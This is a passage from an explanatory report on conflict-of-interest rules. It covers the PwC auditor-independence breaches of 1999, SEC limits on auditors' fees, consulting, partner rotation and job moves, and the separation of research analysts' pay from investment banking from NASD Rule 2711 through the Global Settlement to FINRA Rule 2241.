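PwC, then the world's largest accounting firm, broke the old ban on a large scale. In January 1999 it settled charges that its partners, managers and pension fund had bought clients' shares more than 70 times between 1996 and 1998 (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The firm neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, but agreed to put $2.5 million into an education fund. It also had to investigate its own staff under the supervision of Jess Fardella, an outside lawyer whom the SEC appointed.

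In March 1999 PwC asked its US professionals to report every breach of the independence rules. Fardella and colleagues analysed some 36,000 replies, in which 1,885 people reported 8,064 breaches. About 48 percent of partners (1,301 of 2,698) reported at least one breach, compared with fewer than 2 percent of everyone else. Partners had more money to invest and faced a wider ban.

| Kind of interest | Reported breaches | Share of total |
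|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | 4,248 | 53% |
| Shares | 2,539 | 31% |
| Brokerage accounts, and accounts that move spare cash into investments | 863 | 11% |
| Bank deposits, loans, bonds, insurance, options and other | 414 | 5% |

The total exaggerates the problem in some ways. Holding five funds from the same fund company counted as five breaches, and the database did not record how much money was involved. PwC attributed 46 percent of the breaches to the 1998 merger of Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand that created the firm, because partners from each firm could no longer invest in the other's clients. However, Fardella's team reviewed a sample of these cases and found that about a quarter did not belong in the merger category.

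However, when PwC checked the financial records of 200 randomly chosen partners, 77.5 percent had failed to report at least one breach. The rate was about the same among partners who had reported other breaches (78 percent) and those who had reported none (77 percent). Overall, 86.5 percent of the sampled partners had broken the rules.

Most of the breaches seem to have been careless, although at least one person admitted ignoring the rules on purpose. The most common explanation, given for 3,545 breaches, was that the person had not checked the list of forbidden companies. People blamed a misunderstanding of the rules for 1,561 breaches and ignorance of a spouse's investments for 671. All 12 regional partners who helped run the independence programme had broken the rules, as had 31 of the 43 partners on the firm's top governing bodies. One of the regional partners reported 38 breaches.

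A letter in *Critical of Special Report* (Journal of Accountancy, 2000) argued that the vast majority of the breaches were minor and would not have counted under the narrower ban the SEC was then proposing. This is plausible, since only about 385 of the reported breaches, or 5 percent, involved people who had worked for the SEC-registered client concerned or one of its affiliates. But some of the others probably involved partners in the lead partner's office, who would still have been in breach, and Fardella and his colleagues did not count these cases.

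### How firms monitor holdings

PwC had relied on its staff to consult a list and periodically confirm that they had obeyed the rules. The Journal of Accountancy reported that after the investigation, PwC spent $25 million on a better compliance system, which warns partners and staff of possible conflicts. The SEC also offered accounting firms immunity for all but the most serious past breaches if they let independent lawyers oversee a review of their compliance.

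The exception for accidental breaches gave firms another reason to improve their controls. The profession's own rules already required firms with at least 7,500 professionals to have an electronic tracking system by the end of 2000. At large firms today, partners and managers typically check a list of restricted companies before they invest, then enter their investments in a database that compares them with the list. The firm audits a sample of these partners and managers against their brokerage statements, much as PwC did in 1999. These audits matter because the software cannot detect a holding that nobody has entered.

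QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The regulator has already proposed to rescind some of the quality control requirements it adopted in 2024, including one that would make the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

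### Whether owning shares biases audits

The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses* reports that PwC's leaders told their partners the breaches "did not in any way impair" the firm's objectivity, which is a stronger claim than the investigation can support. Fardella and colleagues came across no sign that the holdings had affected an audit, but they had not set out to look for one. The SEC reviewed the reported cases in which people had worked for SEC-registered clients, and decided to process those clients' filings as usual.

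Even a proper test would probably have been inconclusive. About 60 people had reported doing audit-related work for a total of 33 clients while they or their relatives had a forbidden interest. If 3 percent of similar companies later have to correct their accounts, that rate would mean about one correction among the 33 clients. If the auditors' holdings doubled the risk, there would be about two, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

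Many of these 60 people also had little reason or opportunity to be lenient. Only 14 were partners. Well over half of their breaches involved affiliates of the client rather than the client itself. One partner accounted for 35 breaches with a single shareholding. An auditor who did not know that her husband owned the shares could not have been lenient to protect their value.

The ban makes it hard to study whether owning a client's shares biases auditors. The people who may legally own the shares are mostly those who cannot influence the audit, so researchers can learn little about bias from their holdings. Audit team members who still own shares have usually broken the rule by mistake, often over a small sum, or are hiding the shares from both researchers and their firm.

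A convincing study would compare audits by people who owned shares in the client with audits of similar companies by people who did not. Neither the PwC investigation nor the laboratory experiments on auditors' bias made this comparison. Accounting firms' pension funds might make it possible, if they have invested much more in some clients than in others through outside funds. But few auditors would know the amounts, so even a careful study might find nothing. Countries with weaker bans or public shareholder registers may offer better evidence, because researchers could match auditors' names to their holdings. Regulators could also ask firms for anonymised records of accidental breaches, including the dollar values that PwC's database lacked.

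Some shareholdings might not make an auditor more lenient. An auditor who could not sell her shares for ten years would have some reason to want a fraud exposed before it grew, while one who could sell next month would gain from keeping bad news quiet until then. An auditor may also be biased towards a client simply because it hired her, as in Moore and colleagues' experiment, and a ban on shares would not change that.

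The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients is still easy to defend because it costs auditors little. A limit of zero also saves Ana's firm from arguing with her about how many shares are too many. The SEC therefore did not need to know how much bias the ban would prevent. It would need much better evidence to justify a ban that cost people a large part of their pay.

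## Limits on auditors' fees, consulting work and job moves

An auditor who owns no shares in a client can still profit from pleasing it. Ana, the engagement partner in the Chicago example, works for a firm that depends on its clients' fees. Her firm might also sell the manufacturer tax advice, and the manufacturer might one day hire her as its finance chief. Other parts of Rule 2-01 deal with these sources of income. Most took their present form in 2003, when the SEC implemented the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

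### Fees that depend on the result

An auditor may not charge an audit client a contingent fee, which depends on what the auditor finds or how the work turns out. The SEC gave the example of a $200,000 audit fee, half of which the client would owe only if it sold shares to the public within a year. An auditor who found a problem that scared investors away would cost her firm $100,000.

The ban covers everything the firm sells to the client. For example, a firm might search a client's spending for items that qualify for a tax credit and keep a percentage of the credits it finds. It would then have a reason to accept doubtful credits when it later audited the client's accounts.

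A client may still pay extra at the end of a job if it thinks the work was worth more than the agreed price. The SEC allows this only if the client promised nothing in advance, and warned that its staff would look for side letters. But even without a promise, an auditor who has noticed that satisfied clients pay extra has a reason to please them.

The rule also exempts some tax fees that depend on a court's ruling or a government agency's findings. Accounting firms relied on a similar exception in their profession's own code to charge contingent fees for tax work. In May 2004 the SEC's chief accountant wrote that such fees from audit clients impair independence, according to Ryan's *SEC Prohibits Accounting Firms' Use of Contingency Fees* (2004). The PCAOB adopted its own ban in July 2005, along with a rule on tax services for client executives who oversee financial reporting (SEC, 2006).

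The profession already restricted contingent fees before the SEC adopted its ban in 2000, so researchers have no obvious period without restrictions to study. The argument for the ban hardly needs such evidence, because an evaluator that received half its fee only if an AI model passed would be paid for a particular result.

### Dependence on one client

A fixed fee can also influence an auditor if her firm cannot afford to lose it. Rule 2-01 does not cap the share of a firm's income that comes from one client, but international rules set limits.

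The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that many countries use as a model. Under this code, if a listed company provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the company's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm signs it. After five years above 15 percent, the firm must normally resign. European Union law has a similar 15 percent threshold, measured over three years. It also limits fees for permitted non-audit services to 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

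The 15 percent threshold protects against a small firm's dependence on a large client, but it would not have affected Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen could have earned about $1.35 billion a year from Enron, 26 times what Enron paid, before reaching 15 percent of its worldwide revenue. The EU's limit on consulting would have had more effect. If Enron had paid $25 million for the audit every year, Andersen could have sold it only $17.5 million of other services, instead of the $27 million it did sell.

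A single office of an audit firm may depend on a client much more than the whole firm does. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether offices of the five largest firms were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to them. They found no sign of this, and if anything the offices treated these clients more strictly. A large client can also do the most damage to an auditor's reputation if its accounts turn out to be false.

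### Services an auditor may not sell

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from providing eight kinds of non-audit service to companies they audit, and lets the PCAOB add more. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, a 2003 release explaining the rules, bases the list on concerns already in the general standard of the SEC's independence rule, such as auditors checking their own work.

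| Banned service | What the ban is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Auditing the firm's own entries |
| Designing or running financial information systems | Having to report faults in a system that the firm built |
| Valuations and fairness opinions | Checking the firm's own estimates |
| Actuarial work, such as estimating future insurance claims | Checking the firm's own estimates |
| Internal audit | Becoming part of the controls that the firm must evaluate |
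| Management and recruitment | Making the client's decisions, or judging managers whom the firm recommended |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Promoting the shares of a company whose accounts the firm audits |
| Legal work and expert testimony | Arguing the client's case |

The SEC had already restricted many of these services in 2000. In 2003 it removed several exceptions, including one that let small companies hire their auditor for internal audit work. A firm may still sell any of these services to companies it does not audit.

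Audit firms had suggested a less drastic solution, which was to have different employees do the audit and the consulting. The SEC rejected these "firewalls" in 2000 because auditing standards sometimes require auditors to discuss a consultant's work with the consultant.

Auditors may still give a client tax advice if the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approves it in advance. Some commenters wanted to ban it too, while others argued that it improved the audit. The SEC kept its long-standing view that tax work does not generally impair independence, but it told audit committees to be careful with deals whose only business purpose might be to avoid tax.

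### Whether consulting fees made auditors lenient

When the SEC wrote its 2000 rule, its data suggested that just over a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditor. The rule made companies disclose the fees for these services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, collected data from the first statements with these disclosures, filed between February and June 2001. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that more than 95 percent of the 3,074 companies in the sample had bought non-audit services. Fees for these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

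Frankel and colleagues looked for earnings management, in which a company uses the leeway in accounting rules to raise or lower its reported profit. For example, a company on course to earn 49 cents a share when analysts expect 50 might report 50 by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. A lenient auditor might accept the new assumption.

Companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to narrowly miss analysts' forecasts and more likely to match or beat them by one cent. A typical company that moved from the bottom quarter to the top quarter for non-audit fees as a share of all fees would be 8 percent more likely to match or just beat the forecast. Companies with high non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a statistical model of the industry cannot explain. But they were no more likely to report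 a small increase in profit over the previous year. Karen Nelson, one of the researchers, thought this was because investors at the time cared mainly about forecasts.

These are correlations. An ambitious management team might hire many consultants and push its accountants to meet every forecast, even if its auditor were impartial. Nelson also told MIT Sloan Management Review that the study could not rule out some benefit from auditors learning about a client through other work.

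In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew argued that the results depended on how Frankel and colleagues had analysed the data. Frankel and colleagues had counted unusually large accruals in either direction, including those that lowered reported profits. When Ashbaugh and her colleagues adjusted for companies' performance and looked only at accruals that raised profits, the link with consulting fees disappeared. They also found no reliable link between these fees and whether companies met forecasts.

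Other researchers studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so a lenient auditor should give fewer of them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from keeping a client happy. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports the same result for manufacturers in financial trouble, although those that paid higher audit fees got more warnings.

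A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is a clearer sign that something went wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied restatements from 1995 to 2000. According to a news item, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, the sample was 382 companies that restated their results and 443 similar companies that did not. Fees for financial information systems and internal audit, which Congress had banned auditors from selling to audit clients by 2004, had no significant positive link with restatements. Fees for unspecified services did have some link. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often. This may be because the tax work taught the auditor about the business, or because careful companies buy more tax advice.

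Later studies have revived the case against consulting. In *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, Biswas, Griffin and Lont used a method designed to reduce measurement error and found that, around 2002, higher non-audit fees went with fewer going-concern opinions and more restatements. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange also found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees gave distressed clients fewer warnings. Fewer warnings need not mean worse audits, though, because warning about a company that then survives is also a mistake.

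Consulting fees probably had at most a modest effect on the average audit, but the measures of audit quality are crude. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that studies may have found no effect for that reason. For example, a study of auditors' opinions can't detect an auditor who missed a problem by not looking hard enough. Averages can also hide rare disasters. If consulting fees corrupted one audit in 500, only about six companies in Frankel and colleagues' sample would be affected, but one of them could collapse on the scale of Enron.

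Palmrose also co-wrote a critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, arguing that the SEC had failed to separate auditing from consulting in 2000 mainly because it lacked evidence of harm. Congress did not have much better evidence in 2002. The ban on bookkeeping is still easy to defend, because nobody should audit their own entries. Appearance matters too. When companies first disclosed the fees they paid their auditors, the shares of those with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than others that day.

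### Rewarding partners for sales

Before 2003, some audit firms paid their auditors bonuses for selling other services to the companies they audited. Now a firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for such sales. The ban is meant to stop partners from accepting questionable accounting to protect a sale and from spending audit time on selling.

Ana may still earn a bonus for selling the manufacturer more audit work. Ben, the tax partner, may earn one for selling it tax advice, even if he helps with the audit. The SEC exempted specialists like him because it thought they had little contact with senior management and no overall responsibility for the audit. The rule does not cover junior auditors either.

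The SEC first proposed a stricter rule, but accounting firms objected that it would stop audit partners from receiving a normal share of the firm's profits, some of which come from consulting. The final rule allows profit-sharing. Suppose Ana brings in tax work that earns her firm $300,000 in profit. A 10 percent commission would give her $30,000, while an equal split among 1,000 partners would give her $300. In a firm with nine partners, her equal share would be about $33,000, but the SEC exempted firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed audit clients.

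Profit-sharing weakens Ana's incentive because she splits the gain with so many people. Shares in an AI company do not weaken a person's incentive in this way when that person's holding is very large.

The pay rule also does not restrict rewards for keeping an audit client. In *The Effect of Partner Compensation Schemes and Generally Accepted Accounting Principles on Audit Partner Judgment*, Trompeter (1994) gave audit partners a hypothetical client whose profits looked too high. Partners whose pay depended more on their own office's profits were less likely to insist on a correction than those who shared in the profits of a larger group. The study is small and old, but better evidence is hard to get because firms rarely publish how they pay individual partners.

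### Partner rotation

A partner who has worked with the same managers for many years may trust them too much, or may not want to admit that she missed something earlier. The lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, must therefore leave an audit after five years and stay away for five. Other partners with important roles must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Before 2003, the profession's own rules let lead partners stay for seven years and return after two.

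A new partner has to learn how the business works, which of last year's estimates proved wrong and whom to ask about them. Meanwhile, she may miss things her predecessor would have spotted. The SEC wanted a "fresh look" but also competent auditors, and its first proposal would have rotated many partners off their clients. One commenter said a single multinational client would lose 181 partners in 88 countries. Another put the number at more than 250 in 80 countries.

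The SEC responded by exempting most partners at smaller subsidiaries and specialists such as tax partners. It also let the remaining partners stay on an audit for seven years so that firms could train successors. A partner can spend two years learning about a client and then lead the audit for five. Some commenters wanted companies to change the whole audit firm regularly, as EU law now requires, but the SEC did not adopt this.

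In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusually direct data, a record of the corrections Chinese auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because she knew someone else would soon examine the same accounts.

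The evidence from the United States is less encouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) analysed PCAOB data and found no general decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little benefit from replacing them. The longer partners stayed with a client, the fewer hours they spent on each audit and the more they charged for it, so each rotation creates extra work for the firm. Large firms prepare carefully for these changes, which may explain why the loss of knowledge does not do more visible damage.

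### Auditors who go to work for a client

An auditor who hopes a client will hire her has a reason not to annoy its managers. If she takes the job, she will know how her old firm tests the accounts, and her former colleagues may find it hard to challenge her.

Large firms deal with the first problem by requiring staff to report immediately any job talks with a client. The firm must then take the person off the audit and review her work. The cooling-off period mainly deals with what happens after the move. If Ana joined the manufacturer too soon as chief executive, finance chief or a director, or in another role with influence over its financial statements, her old firm could no longer audit it. She could immediately take a job without that influence, such as head of marketing.

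The wait is nominally a year, but the SEC measures it in completed audits. In the SEC's example, a company files its annual reports on 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005. An auditor who last worked on its accounts in late March 2003 and one who stopped on 5 April 2004 would both have to wait until 11 March 2005. The wait can therefore last from 11 months to almost two years. People who spent ten hours or less on the audit are exempt, unless they were the lead or concurring partner.

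Studies disagree on whether these moves do harm. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an executive or director. These companies also more often met analysts' forecasts exactly or only just beat them. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found little sign of worse accounts when companies hired finance executives from their auditor. Neither study establishes how quickly a former colleague's influence fades, which should determine the length of the waiting period.

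### Why nobody can simply compare audits before and after 2002

Any improvement in audits after 2002 would be hard to attribute to the new rules, because many other things changed at the same time. The PCAOB began inspecting audit firms. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their companies' accounts personally and could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Audit committees took over the hiring of auditors from managers, and large companies' auditors soon had to report on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Other audit firms had also just learned from Andersen's collapse that a scandal could destroy them.

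Most of the independence rules took effect in May 2003, but audit firms had another year to finish existing consulting contracts, and rotation began later for concurring partners than for lead partners. These gaps are too short for researchers to separate the rules' effects, because companies publish audited accounts only once a year.

Companies had to publish the fees they paid their auditors even before the 2002 ban. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that this disclosure had already achieved whatever regulation could, leaving nothing for the ban to improve. If they are right, a comparison that starts in 2000 would make the ban appear to have caused an improvement that came from disclosure.

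Restatements in the United States rose for several years after 2002, but the rise alone doesn't show that accounts got worse. Inspectors and nervous auditors might have found more of the old mistakes.

A better comparison would follow companies that had bought the banned services and similar companies that had not, over the same years. Inspections and criminal penalties would affect both groups, so they could not explain a difference between them. But the buyers may also have had more complicated accounts, in which case the new checks on internal controls would have affected them more.

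Future changes may be easier to study. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the auditor's report on internal controls, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The threshold for the largest class of company would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. The SEC's chief accountant said in the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) that any proposal to change the agency's own independence rules will come in 2027 at the earliest. If the SEC changes the internal-control requirement first, researchers could measure the effect of the reports by comparing companies just above and below the new threshold while the limits on consulting, pay and job moves stay the same for both. They could measure the effect of the independence rules only if the SEC also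 relaxed one of those separately, preferably not for every company at once.

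## How analysts' pay was separated from investment banking

Some audit firms paid partners for selling consulting. Investment banks went further and paid research analysts for helping to win deals. In 1975, regulators abolished the fixed trading commissions that every broker had charged. Competition then drove commissions down, so they covered less of the cost of research, and by the late 1990s banks relied heavily on investment banking fees to fund it.

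### From a deal to a bonus

Suppose an internet company wanted to raise $100 million in 1999 by selling shares to the public. Several banks pitched for the work, and each brought along its internet analyst. The winning bank typically kept about 7 percent of the money raised, or $7 million. At the end of the year, that bank's analyst listed the deals she had helped with, the bankers graded her help, and her managers considered both when setting her bonus. If her bonus included 2 percent of the fee (an invented figure), she earned $140,000 from this deal.

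In late 2000, Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, sent his managers a list of the investment banking deals his team had worked on. According to the New York attorney general's court filing, he told them the team had worked on 52 completed or possible deals in about a year, and that the completed ones had earned Merrill $115 million. His pay rose from about $3 million for 1999 to a guaranteed $12 million for 2001.

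Other banks had conflicts similar to Merrill's. The SEC alleged that J.P. Morgan used analysts' banking work to decide their pay and let banking interests influence which companies they covered, according to a summary of the complaint in NYU SEED, a New York University database of enforcement cases. At Credit Suisse First Boston, technology analysts reported to the head of technology banking. When Goldman Sachs asked one analyst for his three most important goals for 2000, he listed more investment banking revenue for all three.

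### The first rules

In 2002 two organisations policed US brokers, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). That May the SEC approved their first detailed rules on analysts' conflicts of interest, NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472, which were nearly identical. In 2007 the two organisations merged their regulatory work into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

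The final text of the NASD rule, in FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, banned any salary or bonus based on a specific banking deal. It also barred bankers from supervising analysts or influencing the evaluations that determined their pay. A bank could still reward an analyst for a good year of helping bankers without naming any one deal, so in 2003 NASD and the NYSE required a pay committee that reported to the bank's board and could not include bankers. The committee had to approve each lead analyst's pay at least once a year and write down its reasons.

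The committee had to consider the quality and quantity of the analyst's research, how the shares she recommended had performed, and what clients, sales staff and colleagues outside investment banking thought of her. It could not consider her contribution to the banking business.

Congress made some of this compulsory in section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It gave the SEC, or the organisations the SEC oversees, a year to adopt rules to keep bankers from supervising analysts or evaluating them for pay, and to stop banks from punishing an analyst for a negative report. Section 501 requires a bank to tell readers if an analyst's pay depends partly on banking revenue, but does not ban such pay. It also requires analysts to disclose any shares they own in the company they are writing about, but not to sell them.

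The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, in force since April 2003, deals with honesty more directly. In every research report, the analyst must certify that the report reflects her personal views. She must also certify that no part of her pay relates to the specific recommendation, or else disclose the amount, source and purpose of the payment. The regulation does not restrict who sets her pay, which revenue funds it or what she invests in. It would have made the Merrill e-mails even more damaging, because each private insult about a recommended share would have contradicted a signed statement. But an analyst who has talked herself into liking a company can still sign truthfully.

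### What the Global Settlement added

The ten banks in the Global Settlement of April 2003 neither admitted nor denied the charges. They agreed to pay these sums, in millions of dollars:

| Bank | Penalties and repaid profits | Independent research | Investor education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon Smith Barney (Citigroup) | 300 | 75 | 25 | 400 |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | 150 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
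| Merrill Lynch | 100 | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Morgan Stanley | 50 | 75 | 0 | 125 |
| Goldman Sachs | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Bear Stearns | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| J.P. Morgan | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Lehman Brothers | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| UBS Warburg | 50 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Piper Jaffray | 25 | 7.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| **All ten** | **875** | **432.5** | **80** | **1,387.5** |

Merrill had already agreed in 2002 to pay its $100 million. *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (Roland, 2025) puts the 2003 settlement at $875 million, which counts only the penalties and repaid profits. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined in 2004 and paid another $100 million between them. Blodget paid $4 million, Salomon's Jack Grubman paid $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry.

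For five years, each of the ten banks had to use the research money to offer its customers reports from at least three independent firms alongside its own.

The banks also accepted restrictions that their competitors did not face. Research managers and senior executives outside investment banking had to set analysts' pay, with no input from bankers. The pay could not depend on banking revenue, even indirectly, but it could depend on the bank's overall results. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to reflect measurable quality and accuracy, including how the analyst's ratings and target prices had performed, whereas the NASD and NYSE committees only had to consider these measures.

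The settlement also put analysts and bankers in separate offices and restricted how they could communicate. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) calls this a communications firewall. For example, a banker who wanted an analyst's opinion on a possible merger had to go through the bank's compliance staff, who would normally listen in. Bankers and analysts called this chaperoning.

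### The rule now in force

FINRA (2015) replaced the NASD and NYSE rules with Rule 2241, which took effect in two stages that September and December. The new rule dictates fewer procedures and requires each bank to write and enforce its own policies. According to the SEC's order approving the rule, the association of state securities regulators repeatedly raised concerns about this reliance on general principles.

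| | NASD Rule 2711 (final version) | Global Settlement (as signed in 2003) | FINRA Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets pay | Managers outside banking, with yearly approval by a committee without bankers | Research managers and senior executives outside banking | Managers outside banking, with yearly approval by a committee without bankers |
| Which revenue may fund it | Any, but reports must disclose a link to banking revenue | Bank-wide results, but not banking results alone | Any, but reports must disclose a link to banking revenue |
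| What must count | Quality, productivity, performance of recommended shares, ratings from clients and colleagues | Measured quality and accuracy, for a significant part of pay | The same factors as in Rule 2711 |
| What must not count | Specific deals and contributions to banking | Banking revenue and bankers' opinions | Specific deals and contributions to banking |

In some ways Rule 2241 is stricter than the NASD rule it replaced. WilmerHale (2015), a law firm, noted that bankers may no longer read draft reports, whereas the NASD rule had let them check the facts. The current text, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, also bars executives who do banking work from controlling the research budget. Otherwise, bankers who could not cut an analyst's bonus could still have cut the whole department's funding.

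### The analyst's own shares

Unlike Ana, the auditor in the Chicago example, an analyst who covers the manufacturer can own any number of its shares unless her bank forbids it. She must disclose the holding in her reports and whenever she recommends the shares in public. The rule treats her household members' shares as hers.

Rule 2241 restricts an analyst's trading more than her holdings. She may not profit from a report before its readers have had a reasonable chance to act on it, and she may not trade against her own recommendation. If she rates a company "buy", she can buy more of its shares but cannot sell, except in financial hardship. The earlier NASD rule also banned analysts from trading the shares from 30 days before a report to five days after it. Rule 2241 has no fixed ban and leaves the details to the bank.

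An analyst may not buy or receive shares in a company in the industry she covers before it lists. During the internet boom, some analysts had bought cheap shares in start-ups that they later recommended to the public. The ban would have stopped an analyst who covers AI companies from accepting Anthropic shares before its listing in November 2026.

Some banks forbid analysts to own shares in any company they cover. An analyst who already holds such shares may then need to sell them while rating them "buy", so FINRA allows the sale if the bank's lawyers or compliance staff approve a plan for it. Where banks let analysts own these shares, the rule relies on readers to discount the views of an analyst who discloses a stake. People in the coin-jar experiment did not discount such advice enough.

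### How banking money still reaches analysts

Rule 2241 bans pay based on specific deals or on an analyst's contributions to banking, but a bank may still base an analyst's bonus on its total profits, including profits from those deals. Suppose an analyst's $500,000 bonus is proportional to her bank's revenue. If that revenue is $50 billion, a $50 million banking fee would raise her bonus by only $500. At a bank with revenue of $200 million, a $10 million fee would raise it by $25,000.

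The calculation leaves out the analyst's job. When banking business is poor, a bank may cut its research department, and analysts know this.

Firms that do very little investment banking are exempt from some of these rules. A firm qualifies if, over the past three years, it has managed an average of no more than ten deals a year and earned no more than $5 million a year from them. Its bankers may supervise analysts and help set their pay, and it does not need a pay committee, but it still may not pay an analyst for a specific deal.

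Trading also gives analysts an incentive to be optimistic. Rule 2241 does not stop a bank from paying analysts out of trading commissions, and the pay committee must consider the sales force's opinion of them where applicable. Any client can act on a "buy" recommendation, but usually only clients who already own the shares act on a "sell". An analyst can therefore please the sales force with optimistic recommendations, even about companies that will never hire the bank.

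Companies can also pressure analysts directly. In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us and its private equity owners invited ten banks to compete for a role in a planned share sale. They asked each bank's analyst to present separately to the company's managers, who wanted to know whether the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. The banks understood that the presentation would help decide who got the work. FINRA found that all ten had used their analysts to solicit business and offered favourable research, openly or by implication. Toys "R" Us offered nine of them a role but never went through with the sale.

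In December 2014 FINRA fined the ten banks a total of $43.5 million. Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan paid $5 million each. Deutsche Bank, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo paid $4 million each, and Needham, a smaller firm, paid $2.5 million. Seven of the ten had been parties to the Global Settlement. FINRA did not have to show that anyone had paid an analyst for the deal. An analyst may want to help her bank win a deal even if it won't affect her bonus.

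FINRA has since clarified that a bank may name its analyst in a pitch and mention that she covers the industry. It may not advertise her position in an industry ranking, because that could suggest how she will rate the company. But the company can still read her past reports and judge whether she is likely to rate it favorably.

Other cases involve contact between bankers and analysts, or disclosure of conflicts. In 2012 Massachusetts fined Morgan Stanley $5 million because a senior banker had helped Facebook prepare calls to analysts about its weaker revenue outlook shortly before the company went public. In 2025 FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for failing to disclose conflicts of interest in research reports, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*.

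### What regulators have loosened

Judge William Pauley first relaxed the Global Settlement in March 2010, when he approved most of the changes that the banks and the SEC had proposed. But he refused to let bankers and analysts discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone, because he thought allowing this would dismantle the firewall and harm the public interest. Two years later, his *Memorandum & Order* still described separating research from banking as one of the settlement's aims.

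Congress loosened the general rules in 2012 to make it easier for smaller companies to list. Analysts may now attend pitch meetings with an "emerging growth company", roughly one with annual revenue below $1.2 billion, as long as they do not solicit business there. Banks may also publish research on such a company immediately after it lists. The settlement still barred analysts at the banks it covered from attending these pitches.

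For larger companies, Rule 2241 cut the time that an underwriter's analysts must stay silent after a listing to ten days. The NASD rule had required 40 days for the banks managing the sale and 25 for other underwriters. Rule 2241 also dropped the NASD requirement that the managing banks' analysts stay silent for 15 days before and after a lock-up ended, which was meant to keep them from pushing up the price just as insiders became free to sell.

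After Anthropic's listing, analysts at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could start publishing on the company around 29 November 2026 under Rule 2241, rather than on 29 December under the old rule. If each release of locked-up shares had counted as the end of a lock-up, overlapping silent periods would then have barred them from publishing until at least 17 February 2027, except on significant news.

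The largest recent change was to the settlement itself. In 2025 the banks asked the court to end its remaining restrictions, and on 5 December the SEC agreed. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) points out that the 2003 agreement had always allowed new industry rules to replace its terms. In its court filing, the SEC (2025) wrote that Rule 2241 "addresses the same issues and concerns". Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in Merrill's case on 16 December, according to NYU SEED. The next day, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), from the law firm Freshfields, treated the remaining restrictions as ended for all the banks.

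Rule 2241 covers most of the same issues, but it requires "information barriers or other institutional safeguards" rather than a chaperone, so a bank can now permit the conversations about industry trends that Judge Pauley refused to allow in 2010. It also does not require a significant part of an analyst's pay to depend on accuracy. However, all banks now follow the same rule, including competitors that never had to pay for chaperones.

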